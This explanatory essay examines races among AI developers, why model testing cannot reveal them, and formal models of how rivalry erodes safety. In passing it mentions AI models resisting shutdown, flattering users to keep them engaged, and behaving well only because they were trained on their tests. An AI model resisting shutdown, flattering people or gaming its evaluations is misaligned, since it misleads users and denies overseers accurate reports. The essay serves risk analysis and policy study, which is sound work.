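# Competitive races among AI developers and why model testing does not detect them

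## What an AI race is and why testing a model does not reveal it

An AI race is a contest among developers of artificial intelligence in which the rewards for being first lead them to go faster, or do less safety work, than they would if the same rule bound them all. The developers are mostly companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train large general-purpose models and sell access to them. Safety work is whatever they do to keep a model from causing serious harm, such as testing it before release, training it to refuse dangerous requests, protecting it from theft and monitoring how people use it. This work takes time and staff, and a developer that fears a rival will release first has a reason to devote less of both to it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 experts, lists this risk as "competitive dynamics", which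 it defines to include states as well as companies. Speed alone does not make a race, because a developer with no rivals might also hurry if it wants the revenue or thinks its product will do good.

The term "AI race" covers both a commercial race, in which companies compete for customers, capital and staff, and an interstate race, in which states compete for military, economic or political advantage. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes competitive pressure in both settings and argues that even companies that want to take more care may have to keep pace to survive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that the two races differ mainly in their remedies. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change companies' incentives to take risks, and the usual obstacle is that regulators lack money and competence. Between countries,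 no one has the authority to impose even an ideal scheme. They quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from acting at machine speed. The two races can intensify each other, since a government that fears a foreign rival may hesitate to slow its own companies, but a law that resolves the commercial race in one country does not resolve the interstate race.

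### Model testing and capability thresholds

Model testing means measuring what one AI model can do or tends to do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gave an early blueprint for using it to guard against large-scale harm. Tests of dangerous capabilities check whether a model has the skills needed to cause such harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, helping to build weapons, deceiving people, or copying itself onto other computers. In one Google DeepMind test of manipulation, for example, the model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word in conversation. Alignment tests check whether the model is inclined to use its capabilities harmfully, for instance whether it resists shutdown or gives in to a malicious user.

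Before a large training run, developers can test smaller or earlier models for warning signs and, if they find any, postpone the run, change the training method or settle for a weaker model. Before release, they can use test results to decide whether to release the model and with what guardrails. Shevlane and colleagues propose that outside researchers and auditors test the model too. Because all this takes time, they suggest that an industry standard or a regulation could set a minimum testing period before release.

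A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a company's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards or a halt. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that itself tests models, compares the published policies of twelve companies. Nine set thresholds. Nine include conditions for withholding a release, and eight include conditions for halting development, if a model develops a dangerous ability before adequate safeguards are ready. OpenAI's policy, for example, has two levels. A model reaches "High" when it could significantly increase an existing danger, such as by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI may then release it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At "Critical", where the danger would be of a new kind, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it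 plans a release. In practice, testers measure the ability, and the company compares it with the threshold. If the model has crossed the threshold, the company judges whether its own safeguards are good enough.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold takes a good deal of judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. Part of the difficulty applies to model testing in general. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound, because a model that fails a task may only have had the wrong prompt. GPT-3, an early OpenAI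 language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better when prompted to write out its reasoning step by step. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that capability results do not directly measure risk, because they do not show how large the overall danger is or whether the safeguards are in proportion to it.

Better methods could close some of these gaps, but they would not help with racing because of the kind of risk a race is.

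### Accident, misuse and structure

In 2019, people who worked on AI risk usually divided it into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which someone uses a working system to cause harm. The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe, writing that year, thought this left out a great deal. Both categories focus attention on the last step in the causal chain, the faulty system or the culpable user, and therefore on remedies at that step, such as more careful engineers, restricted access and punishment. They proposed adding a structural perspective, in which analysts study how a technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives shape what people do with the technology.

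One historical illustration is the European railway system before the First World War. According to a well-known interpretation, interlocking timetables meant that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped widen a war that many of them entered for defensive reasons. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered. If the interpretation is right, the railways helped widen the war even though they worked as designed and nobody misused them.

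Structure differs from the other two headings in what would have happened if one person or company had behaved differently. If the danger would have largely disappeared, the trouble lay with that agent; if it would have stayed about the same, the trouble lay in the situation. They suggest that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. A race among several developers looks like a steep slope. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes the same argument from inside a company, saying that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. This conclusion is convenient for a company that would rather not pause, but it is also what the counterfactual would lead one to expect.

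Competitive pressure can contribute to what first looks like a purely technical accident. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car struck and killed a pedestrian, and commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off its emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit.

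Cases like this have caused some confusion about whether "structural" names a separate class of risks. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an essay written with the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, treats the term mainly as a way of looking at any risk, so the Uber crash can be partly an accident and still have structural causes. One commenter objected to calling the crash even partly an accident, since the engineers must have known that they were making the car less safe. The dispute is partly about blame. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular party was in the wrong. But competitive pressure can explain why a company cut a corner without excusing it. Grey and Segerie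 (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, avoid the classification problem by placing race dynamics outside their risk categories, as an amplifier that makes every kind of AI risk more likely and more severe.

Shevlane and colleagues exclude structural risks from their blueprint for testing models. They write that model evaluation reveals less about these risks because so much depends on factors outside the model. Dafoe, who helped devise the structural perspective, also co-wrote this blueprint.

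### The same model in two positions

Suppose a developer finishes a model, and testers find that it crosses the threshold for helping novices make biological weapons. Building and checking the safeguards will take twenty weeks, and the nearest rival is a year behind. The developer can complete the safeguards, release the model and still be thirty-two weeks ahead.

Suppose the same model, with the same scores, belonged instead to one of three developers who were almost level. The other two would have equivalent models in three and five weeks and would release them immediately. If the first developer spent twenty weeks on safeguards, it would release third, seventeen weeks after the first release. To release first, it would have to finish the safeguard work in less than three weeks or decide that less of it was enough.

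A developer that leads its nearest rival by time *L*, and whose safety work takes time *s*, can finish that work and remain first only if *s* < *L*. Test scores help determine *s* because they show which safeguards the model requires, but they contain no information about *L*. Companies keep their schedules secret, so a developer acts on its own estimate of *L*, and a mistaken belief that a rival is close creates as much pressure as a correct one.

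Anthropic has written this dependence into its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in the original 2023 version, the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. That commitment did not depend on rivals. In version 3.4, the promises to delay do depend on them, and cover models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safeguards, it will match them, and delay until it does. Neither promise applies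 if rivals are close and some lack strong safeguards, though Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. So whether Anthropic has promised to delay a model with given test scores can depend on facts about other companies.

A test result describes one system under given test conditions. Competitive pressure arises between at least two developers and depends on how far apart they are, how much they gain by being first, what each believes about the others, and whether a common rule binds them. These factors can all change while the model stays the same, so even a perfectly accurate test of the model would give the same result before and after the change.

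Testing can still provide some information about races. Comparing scores for several companies' models gives a rough idea of how far apart the companies are, at least for models that outsiders can access. A test may also help show how much a company could gain from being ahead, since a model that can do much of the work of AI research might let its owner turn a small lead into a large one. But readers of these results still need to find out who is competing and what they would do under a shared limit.

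### Whether racing leaves traces in the model

A serious objection is that if developers under pressure weaken their safeguards, the weakness should appear in the model, and a test should find it. An expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for example, names competition as a major factor in the tendency of chatbots to tell users whatever keeps them engaged. Testers can measure flattery, as well as how easily a malicious user gets past a model's refusals. With data on enough models from different companies over several years, an analyst might even show that behaviour gets worse as the gap between rivals narrows.

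That would be valuable evidence, but the size of the gap would have to come from a source other than the tests. The inference is even weaker for a single model because, as the same expert acknowledges, such behaviour can have many causes. A model may flatter because its developer hurried, because users rewarded flattery during training, or because nobody yet knows how to train it out. The flattery looks the same in each case, though each cause needs a different remedy. Even if a developer repairs one model, it can face the same pressure to hurry with the next.

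A clean test result does not rule out a race either. A hurried developer might drop work that does not affect the model's behaviour, such as protecting the model's files from theft, monitoring use after release, and preparing a response to incidents. Developers can also train a model, deliberately or by accident, on the tests it will have to pass. Shevlane and colleagues compare the deliberate version to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, and warn that good behaviour learned this way would probably not carry over to other situations.

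Racing also affects the test itself. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists competitive pressure as a source of risk because developers may cut corners on safety evaluation and put the effort into capabilities instead. Grey and Segerie likewise describe pressure to deploy before adequate testing. Neither work measures the size of this effect, but there is some evidence that testers short of time do worse work. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. It admitted that some earlier tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Those deadlines came from Anthropic's own policy, but a rival's release date could put similar pressure on testers. Because tests give only a lower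 bound on a model's abilities, testers with less time will tend to find less ability, and a model that should have crossed a threshold may appear to fall short of it.

### What an examiner of the company can see

These limits do not apply to examining companies. Someone with access to a developer's records can see how many weeks the testers had, whether managers moved a release date after a competitor's announcement, how many people work on safeguards, and what happened when those people objected. In the Uber case, a test of the car could have shown that it failed to brake, but it took an inquiry into the company to establish that engineers had disabled the brake, and why.

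Shevlane and colleagues already allow for a similar external audit of how a company decided to release a model that turned out to be unsafe. METR tests developers' models and also reviews the developers' own risk assessments. Anthropic's policy provides for a third party to check about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. The policy also requires the company to report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' whenever it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that others impose risk anyway. An outside reader of that comparison would see the competitive pressure fairly directly, or at least the company's account of it.

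The access is still narrow. The annual check covers procedure, not results, and the policy guarantees a full outside review of a risk report only when the report covers models past the AI-research threshold and the public version omits important information. One company's files also contain only guesses about what its rivals are doing. To establish that developers are racing, meaning that they do less safety work than they would under a common rule, an examiner would need access to several developers' files and would then have to estimate how each developer would behave under a rule that does not yet exist.

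## Simple models of why rivalry lowers safety

A formal model is one way to estimate how developers would behave under a common rule. The modeler specifies what each developer wants and can do, then compares their choices with and without the rivalry. In the simplest models, all developers choose once, simultaneously and irreversibly. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) place two earlier models in this class, one from 2013 and one from 2026. Their own paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studies firms that keep adjusting to each other.

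### How careful the leader can afford to be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI. It was a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. Each team starts with a random capability *c* between zero and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions do not affect these probabilities.

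A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the same model to companies, gives two reasons why a company's enmity might be below 1: coming first may not be a great advantage, and a disaster may damage the wider economy the company depends on.

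Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *Δ*. To overtake, the second team has to set its safety more than *Δ* below the leader's. If the leader has chosen *s*, the second team can win with a safety level just under *s* − *Δ*, and because it values its own success at 1, its expected payoff is also just under *s* − *Δ*. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s* and the second team values that outcome at 1 − *e*, so it expects *s*(1 − *e*). It has no reason to overtake as long as

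*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *Δ*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing first place, so it chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula. Teams further back do not affect the leader's choice, since they would have to cut their safety even more to win.

At full enmity, the leader's safety level equals its lead. A lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.6 lowers that chance to 40%. If enmity is only 0.5, a leader with a lead of 0.2 can keep a safety level of 0.4. The second team could then overtake by choosing a safety level just under 0.2, for an expected payoff of about 0.2, but it can expect about the same by doing nothing (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). At the same enmity, a lead of 0.6 is more than enough for complete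 safety.

The leader dislikes disasters as much as anyone, but it accepts an 80% chance of one because its caution is limited by how far its rival would go to win. Suppose the two capabilities are 0.9 and 0.7, and enmity is full. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, it scores 0.4, and the second team can win by choosing 0.29 and scoring 0.41. At full enmity the second team has nothing to lose, so it would drop every precaution, and score 0.7, before it let the leader win. To match that score, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.2.

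If a common rule required complete safety from both teams, their scores would be −0.1 and −0.3, the same team would win, and there would be no disaster. The race therefore lowers safety without changing who wins. At any enmity below 1, the losing team would also be better off under the rule, because it would get 1 − *e* for certain instead of with probability *s*. At full enmity it gets nothing either way, so it has no reason to agree to the rule.

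The model measures a lead by how much safety a team could add before using it up. With a lead of 0.2, a team could go a fifth of the way from no precautions to complete safety, but this does not correspond to any particular number of months. If precautions slow a team only slightly compared with the differences in skill between teams, *μ* is high, leads are large in these units, and disasters are rare. If skill hardly matters and cutting corners decides the race, *μ* is close to zero, and the teams take no precautions at all in equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Armstrong and colleagues think there is little anyone can do about *μ*, which depends mostly on the technology. They see more hope in reducing enmity, for instance by building trust or merging projects, although they also find that teams are safest when none of them knows anyone's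 capability, including its own.

### Racing at an expected loss

In that model a team cannot use resources to increase its capability. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) give each firm limited resources to divide between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Putting resources into speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first, while putting them into safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI.

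They then ask what happens when more firms share the same total resources, which they call fragmentation. Total speed rises, and so does the risk of doom if AGI arrives, because the industry moves resources out of safety. A single firm with all the resources would have nobody to beat, so it could keep spending on safety until the extra safety was no longer worth the delay. With several firms, each can also gain by taking the prize from the others, and it keeps that gain for itself while all of them share the added danger.

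The model also has a critical market size, below which a firm can expect to profit from achieving AGI. Above that size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms still race. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. The effect on doom risk of giving each firm more resources also changes sign at the critical size.

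Suppose, using invented figures, that safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that wins and nothing to the others, that a catastrophe is a loss of 100 for every firm, and that the chance of catastrophe is 60% whoever wins. Even a firm certain to win would expect 40 − 60 = −20, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But no firm can bring that about alone; it can only choose whether to race while the others do. With four evenly matched firms, each expects −50 from racing (a quarter of the 40, minus the 60). A firm that drops out gives up its expected gain of 10 and still faces the risk the other three create. Dropping out is better for the firm only if its departure reduces the chance of catastrophe from 60% to below 50%.

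That last condition is the most open to challenge. If a firm far ahead of the rest left, it might well lower the risk by ten points, and the argument for staying would then fail. The argument is strongest for a firm that is one of several near-equals, or believes it is.

A firm in this position would welcome a rule that stopped everyone. According to the University of Chicago, Bueno de Mesquita thinks this may help explain why some AI executives call for regulation while they invest billions in development. A less flattering explanation is that these executives want to keep their lead. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the firms already in front. Both explanations predict the same public statements, so we cannot use them to tell which is right.

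### Whether more rivals make a race worse

One of the three economists who wrote the NBER paper had reached a different conclusion about the number of rivals a year earlier. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, starts from a worry among Manhattan Project physicists that a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Each developer in the model decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. If any developer goes past an unknown critical level, the catastrophe hits them all, so the danger depends only on the developer that has loosened most. If there is no catastrophe, the developers compete for a prize, and looser restrictions improve a developer's odds of winning it.

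The developer with the loosest safety standards sets the danger for everyone, so a stricter rival can relax to the same level without adding risk, and doing so improves its odds of winning. They therefore all end up equally loose. How loose they can be depends on the developer that values winning most, because it is the most tempted to relax a little further than the rest.

This temptation weakens as the number of developers *N* grows, because one small step is less likely to decide who wins. Going slightly beyond the others raises a developer's chance of winning in proportion to (*N* − 1)/*N*², which is 0.25 with two developers, 0.16 with five and 0.09 with ten. The harm a developer risks by taking the step hardly changes, because, in Polborn's words, "dead is dead". Two developers are therefore more dangerous than a larger group, and also more dangerous than a single developer, which has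 nobody to beat.

In Polborn's numerical example, the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. Suppose the contest is very decisive, so that a developer who loosens restrictions by 1% more than an equal rival improves its odds of beating that rival from even to about 1.35 to 1. The chance of catastrophe is then 42% with two developers, 32% with five and 21% with ten. If the same 1% improves the odds only to 1.03 to 1, the chance with two developers is 7%. The number of rivals matters in this example, but decisiveness matters much more. If the contest is decisive enough, every developer drops restrictions altogether, however small the prize.

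These percentages describe the safest equilibrium. Another equilibrium, however many developers there are, is for everyone to be as reckless as possible, because a developer that held back alone would lose the prize without making anyone safer. Polborn cites an argument by the economist Jack Hirshleifer that players would naturally settle on the best equilibrium. Ten developers might find that harder than two, which would remove some of the benefit of having more developers.

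Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, agrees with the NBER paper. In Gan's model, companies choose how much of their computing power to put into making their AI more capable. When two companies compete, each puts in 11%. With three companies the share rises to 50%, and with four it reaches 95%, the maximum the model allows. The table compares the resulting chance of catastrophe with the chances from the other two models. The first row assumes public capabilities, full enmity and *μ* = 1, and averages over all the leads that chance might produce. The last row is the decisive version of the example above.

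| Model | 2 rivals | 3 rivals | 4 rivals | 5 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | 67% | 75% | 80% | 83% |
| Gan | 53% | 75% | 81% | 81% |
| Polborn | 42% | 39% | 35% | 32% |

Levels cannot be compared across rows, because each model has its own units and made-up inputs. The last row falls while the others rise, and that difference needs explaining.

In the first row, more teams mean a smaller expected gap between the best two. The average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five, so the leader can take fewer precautions without losing its lead. But more teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With enmity at 0.5 and *μ* = 1, going from two teams to five still raises the chance of disaster from 56% to 72%. With *μ* = 5, the chance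 falls from 3% to 1.3%.

Gan and Polborn disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about how much of the danger a developer creates for itself. In Polborn's model, a developer that goes further than the others raises everyone's risk, including its own, by the full amount, whether it has one rival or nine. Gan's main version assumes that the industry's total danger at a given speed stays the same when another developer joins, so each developer's share of it falls, from a third with three developers to a fifth with five. As its share shrinks, each developer has less reason to slow down.

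Gan also tries the other assumption, in which each company's danger stays the same and a newcomer adds its own. The part of the incentive that comes from the contest then has the same form in both models. If *π* is the value of the prize divided by what a developer stands to lose in a catastrophe, this part is proportional to

(*N* − 1)*π* / [*N*(*N* + *π*)].

Gan sets *π* at 3, which makes the expression largest with three companies and smaller as more join. Polborn's claim that two is the worst number holds only if *π* is at most 1; above that, three are worse than two. Polborn considers this limit on *π* a mild condition, because a developer with *π* = 1 would accept a coin toss between the prize and the catastrophe, and almost everyone would refuse. That seems right for people thinking about their own survival, but it is less clear for a company that considers only its commercial value,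 which cannot fall below zero, and hopes to multiply that value several times by winning.

Under the same assumptions about danger, both models predict that, beyond a certain point, each company races less hard as others join. Total risk can still rise because each new company adds its own danger. In all the cases Gan calculated, total risk rose as the number of companies went from one to five, though Gan does not claim that it must.

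Whether a newcomer adds danger depends on how closely the developers' failures are linked. If each of five developers had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so is 41%. If a single unknown fact about the technology determined the outcome for all of them, the chance would stay at 10%. The risk of igniting the atmosphere was of the second kind, since the physics was the same for the Americans and the Germans. AI is probably somewhere in between. Developers use similar methods and may well share the same blind spots, but each could also make mistakes in its own training runs or have its own model files stolen. This gives some support to the view that more developers mean more total risk, but it does not support the steepness of the rise in the table.

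The models also differ in whether a new company adds resources. In the NBER paper, total resources stay fixed and more firms divide them. This describes the breakup of a company better than the entry of a new one with fresh capital. Gan gives every company its own computing power. In Polborn's model, developers can loosen a restriction without using any resources.

Policy conclusions depend on these choices. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments. Under Polborn's assumptions, a merger that left one developer would reduce the danger, but mergers from five developers to two would increase it. A regulator who wanted to use any of these results would first need evidence from outside the models to decide which assumptions fit the industry.

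### What the numbers can bear

In all of these models, the developers would rather avoid a catastrophe and understand the odds, yet they accept more risk than they would under a common rule. The models are therefore most useful for showing that it is invalid to argue that the danger from racing must be small because no company would knowingly risk a catastrophe that would destroy it too. The models are also a guide to what to look for in real companies, such as the size of the lead, how much worse it is to come second, and what share of the consequences a developer would bear itself.

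These models provide very little evidence about how strong the effect is. The 80% chance of disaster at a lead of 0.2 follows from subtracting safety from capability one for one, but nobody has measured how much safety offsets a given amount of capability, or knows how to convert a lead of six months into the model's units. Gan states that the baseline numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of catastrophe risk. RAND, an American research institute that modelled an international race to AGI, concedes that its model "does not capture the full complexity of present-day racing dynamics".

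Evidence that merely fits a model does little to show how much rivalry lowers safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between the United States and China, points out that major AI laboratories have shut down safety teams, and finds this consistent with its claim that fear of coming second makes developers undervalue waiting. The closures do fit that claim, but a company might also close a team because of an internal quarrel or a reorganisation, or because it thought the work belonged elsewhere. Estimating the effect of rivalry would require cases in which pressure from rivals changed while the other possible causes stayed the same.

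Letting each developer choose only once is also a limitation. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) notes that a static race, such as that of Armstrong and colleagues, leaves out what rivals can observe and how they coordinate over time. The leader in the worked example cut its safety to 0.2 because the second team was willing to abandon every precaution, and neither could wait to see what the other did. Real developers can slow down for a month, watch whether a rival does the same, and speed up again if it does not.

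## Models of when rivals slow down together

Pacing means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down this way, and the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh ask when companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them, even though a rival could then overtake them.

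### Two firms that can react to each other

In their September 2026 model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (racing). A safety level, which represents safety research and institutions' preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the safety level. Once the leader goes above it, both firms face a hazard (a chance per unit of time) of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. A pause does not remove this hazard at once, because an AI model that is too capable for current safety methods stays dangerous until safety catches up.

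A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate *β*. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at *α* − *β*. If both pace, moving only as fast as safety allows, each firm's profit grows at only *g*(*α* − *β*), but there is no danger.

In the simplest case the hazard is the same, *λ*, at any distance above the safety level. If the firms start level with each other and with safety, and discount future profits at rate *r*, then each unit of current profit is worth

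1 / [*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)] if both pace forever, and

1 / [*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)] if both race forever.

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when *λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). With a safety speed *g* of 0.5 and a net gain from joint progress *α* − *β* of 0.2, the hazard *λ* must be at least 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If the unit of time is a year, a hazard of 0.1 means a little under a 10% chance of disaster each year. The discount rate does not affect the threshold because it enters the values of pacing and racing in the same way.

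Preferring joint pacing to joint racing is not enough to make firms pace, since each chooses only its own speed. Fudenberg and Koh therefore derive separate cutoffs for the two equilibria:

- pacing is an equilibrium if *λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*);
- racing is an equilibrium if *λ* ≤ (1 − *g*)*α*.

The lower cutoff is the same as in the comparison of values. Below it, either firm gains by abandoning pacing and racing alone. Its rival cannot go faster than full speed, so the firm earns at least what joint racing would give it, which is more than pacing gives.

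The upper cutoff comes from the case of a leader exactly at the safety level whose rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows briefly to the speed of safety, it avoids the hazard *λ* meanwhile but gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α*. The loss involves *α* rather than *α* − *β* because the rival does not slow down in return. If the hazard is above the cutoff, slowing down is worthwhile even if the rival never does, so racing cannot be an equilibrium.

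The upper cutoff depends on *α* as well as on the 0.2 difference between *α* and *β*. If *α* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.3, the upper cutoff is 0.25. Firms always race at hazards below 0.1, may either race or pace between 0.1 and 0.25, and cannot settle into permanent racing above 0.25. When the hazard grows with distance above the safety level, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective" hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

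In the middle range, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader is at the safety level with a rival close behind. With the same technology, profits and hazard, the leader either slows down or races, depending on what it expects the rival to do after drawing level. If it expects the rival to pace, it slows down, and both are safe from then on. If it expects the rival to keep racing, it races, because racing immediately is worth 0.3448 per unit of current profit, while slowing down until the rival draws level is worth 0.3396.

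The firms can sustain the better outcome, in which both pace, by threatening to race forever if either speeds up. This threat is credible in the middle range, because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. But firms that cooperate do not necessarily choose safety. Under some conditions, both can earn more by taking turns running ahead of the safety level than by pacing, and they will accept some danger because they are maximising profit.

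### Starting late and making the danger smaller

Pacing also requires that the firms are not already too far above the safety level, so an agreement that would have worked early can fail later even if the firms and the hazard are the same. Suppose, in the example above, that the hazard is 0.2 a year, the discount rate is 0.3, and the firms are level with each other but above the safety level. If safety will need *t* years to catch up, pausing until then and pacing afterwards is worth 2 + 3*e*^(−0.5*t*) per unit of current profit, while racing is worth 3.33. The firms will therefore pause if the wait is shorter than about 1.6 years. If it is longer, they will race, because they would lose too much growth by waiting and be exposed to the hazard for too long.

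The cutoffs imply that safety work can increase the danger firms face if it makes being ahead of safety less hazardous. At a hazard of 0.15, the firms in the example can pace and face no danger. If a new technique cut the hazard to 0.08, permanent pacing would no longer be an equilibrium, and firms that raced instead would face a danger of about 8% a year. Safety work that raises the safety speed, *g*, makes pacing easier to sustain. At a safety speed of 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 0.1 and 0.25 to 0.04 and 0.1, so firms will pace at hazards where they would previously have raced.

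The model is simpler than real competition. It has only two firms, spending more on safety doesn't make it advance faster, and both firms know the hazard and see each other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also study hidden progress, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Real companies disagree about the hazard, and a company that puts it at 0.05 has no reason to pace alongside one that puts it at 0.3. However, the firms in the model lose only their own profits in a disaster, and they would pace more readily if they also cared about harm to others.

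### How far firms go when stopping is permanent

In *Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh wrote two months earlier, a firm that stops cannot start again. Both firms develop at the same speed until they stop, and each sees immediately when the other stops. The danger comes only from developing the technology, so it ends once both have stopped, and both keep earning from what they have built.

Continuing a little longer raises a firm's future profits by some percentage but also risks losing them all. The firm wants to stop when the risk of losing them exceeds the percentage gain. In any equilibrium, the more advanced firm goes at least as far as it would if its rival had never started. It goes no further than a firm would if it were level with its rival and believed, at every moment, that the rival was about to stop. That belief makes continuing look more profitable than it is, because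 a rival that stopped would soon fall behind.

Firms do not go past the upper bound because each can see what the other does. At that bound, continuing is no longer worth the risk even if the rival has stopped. A firm can therefore safely stop first, because it knows its rival will notice and want to stop too.

In an example from the paper, the value of a firm's product grows at a rate of 0.3 as it develops, and the more capable firm gets a larger share of the market. When two firms are equally capable, the chance of taking market share adds 0.5 to the gain from continuing. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. The upper bound is then 3.5 units of time, when the hazard reaches 0.8, and the lower bound is 1.9. If the firms could commit to stopping together, they would stop at 1.0, when the hazard reaches 0.3, because market share that one firm takes from the other does not benefit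 the pair. The chance of disaster before they stop is 22% under the joint commitment, 44% at the lower bound and 78% at the upper bound.

Perfect visibility thus puts an upper bound on the race, but it does not bring the firms down to the level they would choose together, because stopping is permanent. If both planned to stop at 1.0, either could wait a moment longer, see that the other had stopped for good, and carry on alone with a growing lead. Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms never stop together below the upper bound, and in the equilibrium they compute for these values, both firms reach it. If firms could restart, the threat of doing so might hold both to an earlier stop, but it might also sustain a race beyond the upper bound.

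The result also changes if the danger continues after development stops. A firm then bears the existing hazard whether or not it goes on, so only the increase affects its decision. It stops when the percentage gain is at most *λ*′ / (*r* + *λ*), where *λ*′ is the rate at which the hazard is growing. If the hazard is high but constant, this fraction is zero and the firms never stop. Raising the hazard by the same amount throughout makes them go further, because firms already likely to lose everything have less to protect. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. It doesn't arise in their September model because the safety level keeps rising during a pause, so a firm can wait until the danger has passed.

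### Trust that the rival would stop

So far, each firm has known that its rival is rational, in the sense that it will stop when stopping is in its interest. *Racing to Ruin* also considers a firm that thinks its rival might be of a type that never stops. In the paper's example, the hazard is 1 and the gain from going on is 0.5, so both firms would rather stop at once if the other did. Per unit of current profit, a firm gets 10 if both stop, 1.18 if both race forever, and 0.74 if it stops and the rival never does. If *p* is the probability that the rival is rational, and a rational rival responds immediately, stopping first is worthwhile when

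10*p* + 0.74(1 − *p*) ≥ 1.18,

which holds once *p* reaches about 5%. Below that, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. Above it, two rational firms might still each wait for the other, but the chance that they race forever falls quickly as trust grows. When each thinks there is a 20% probability that the other is rational, that chance is at most 4%. If a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a delay, there can also be an intermediate range of trust in which rational firms may either stop at once or race forever.

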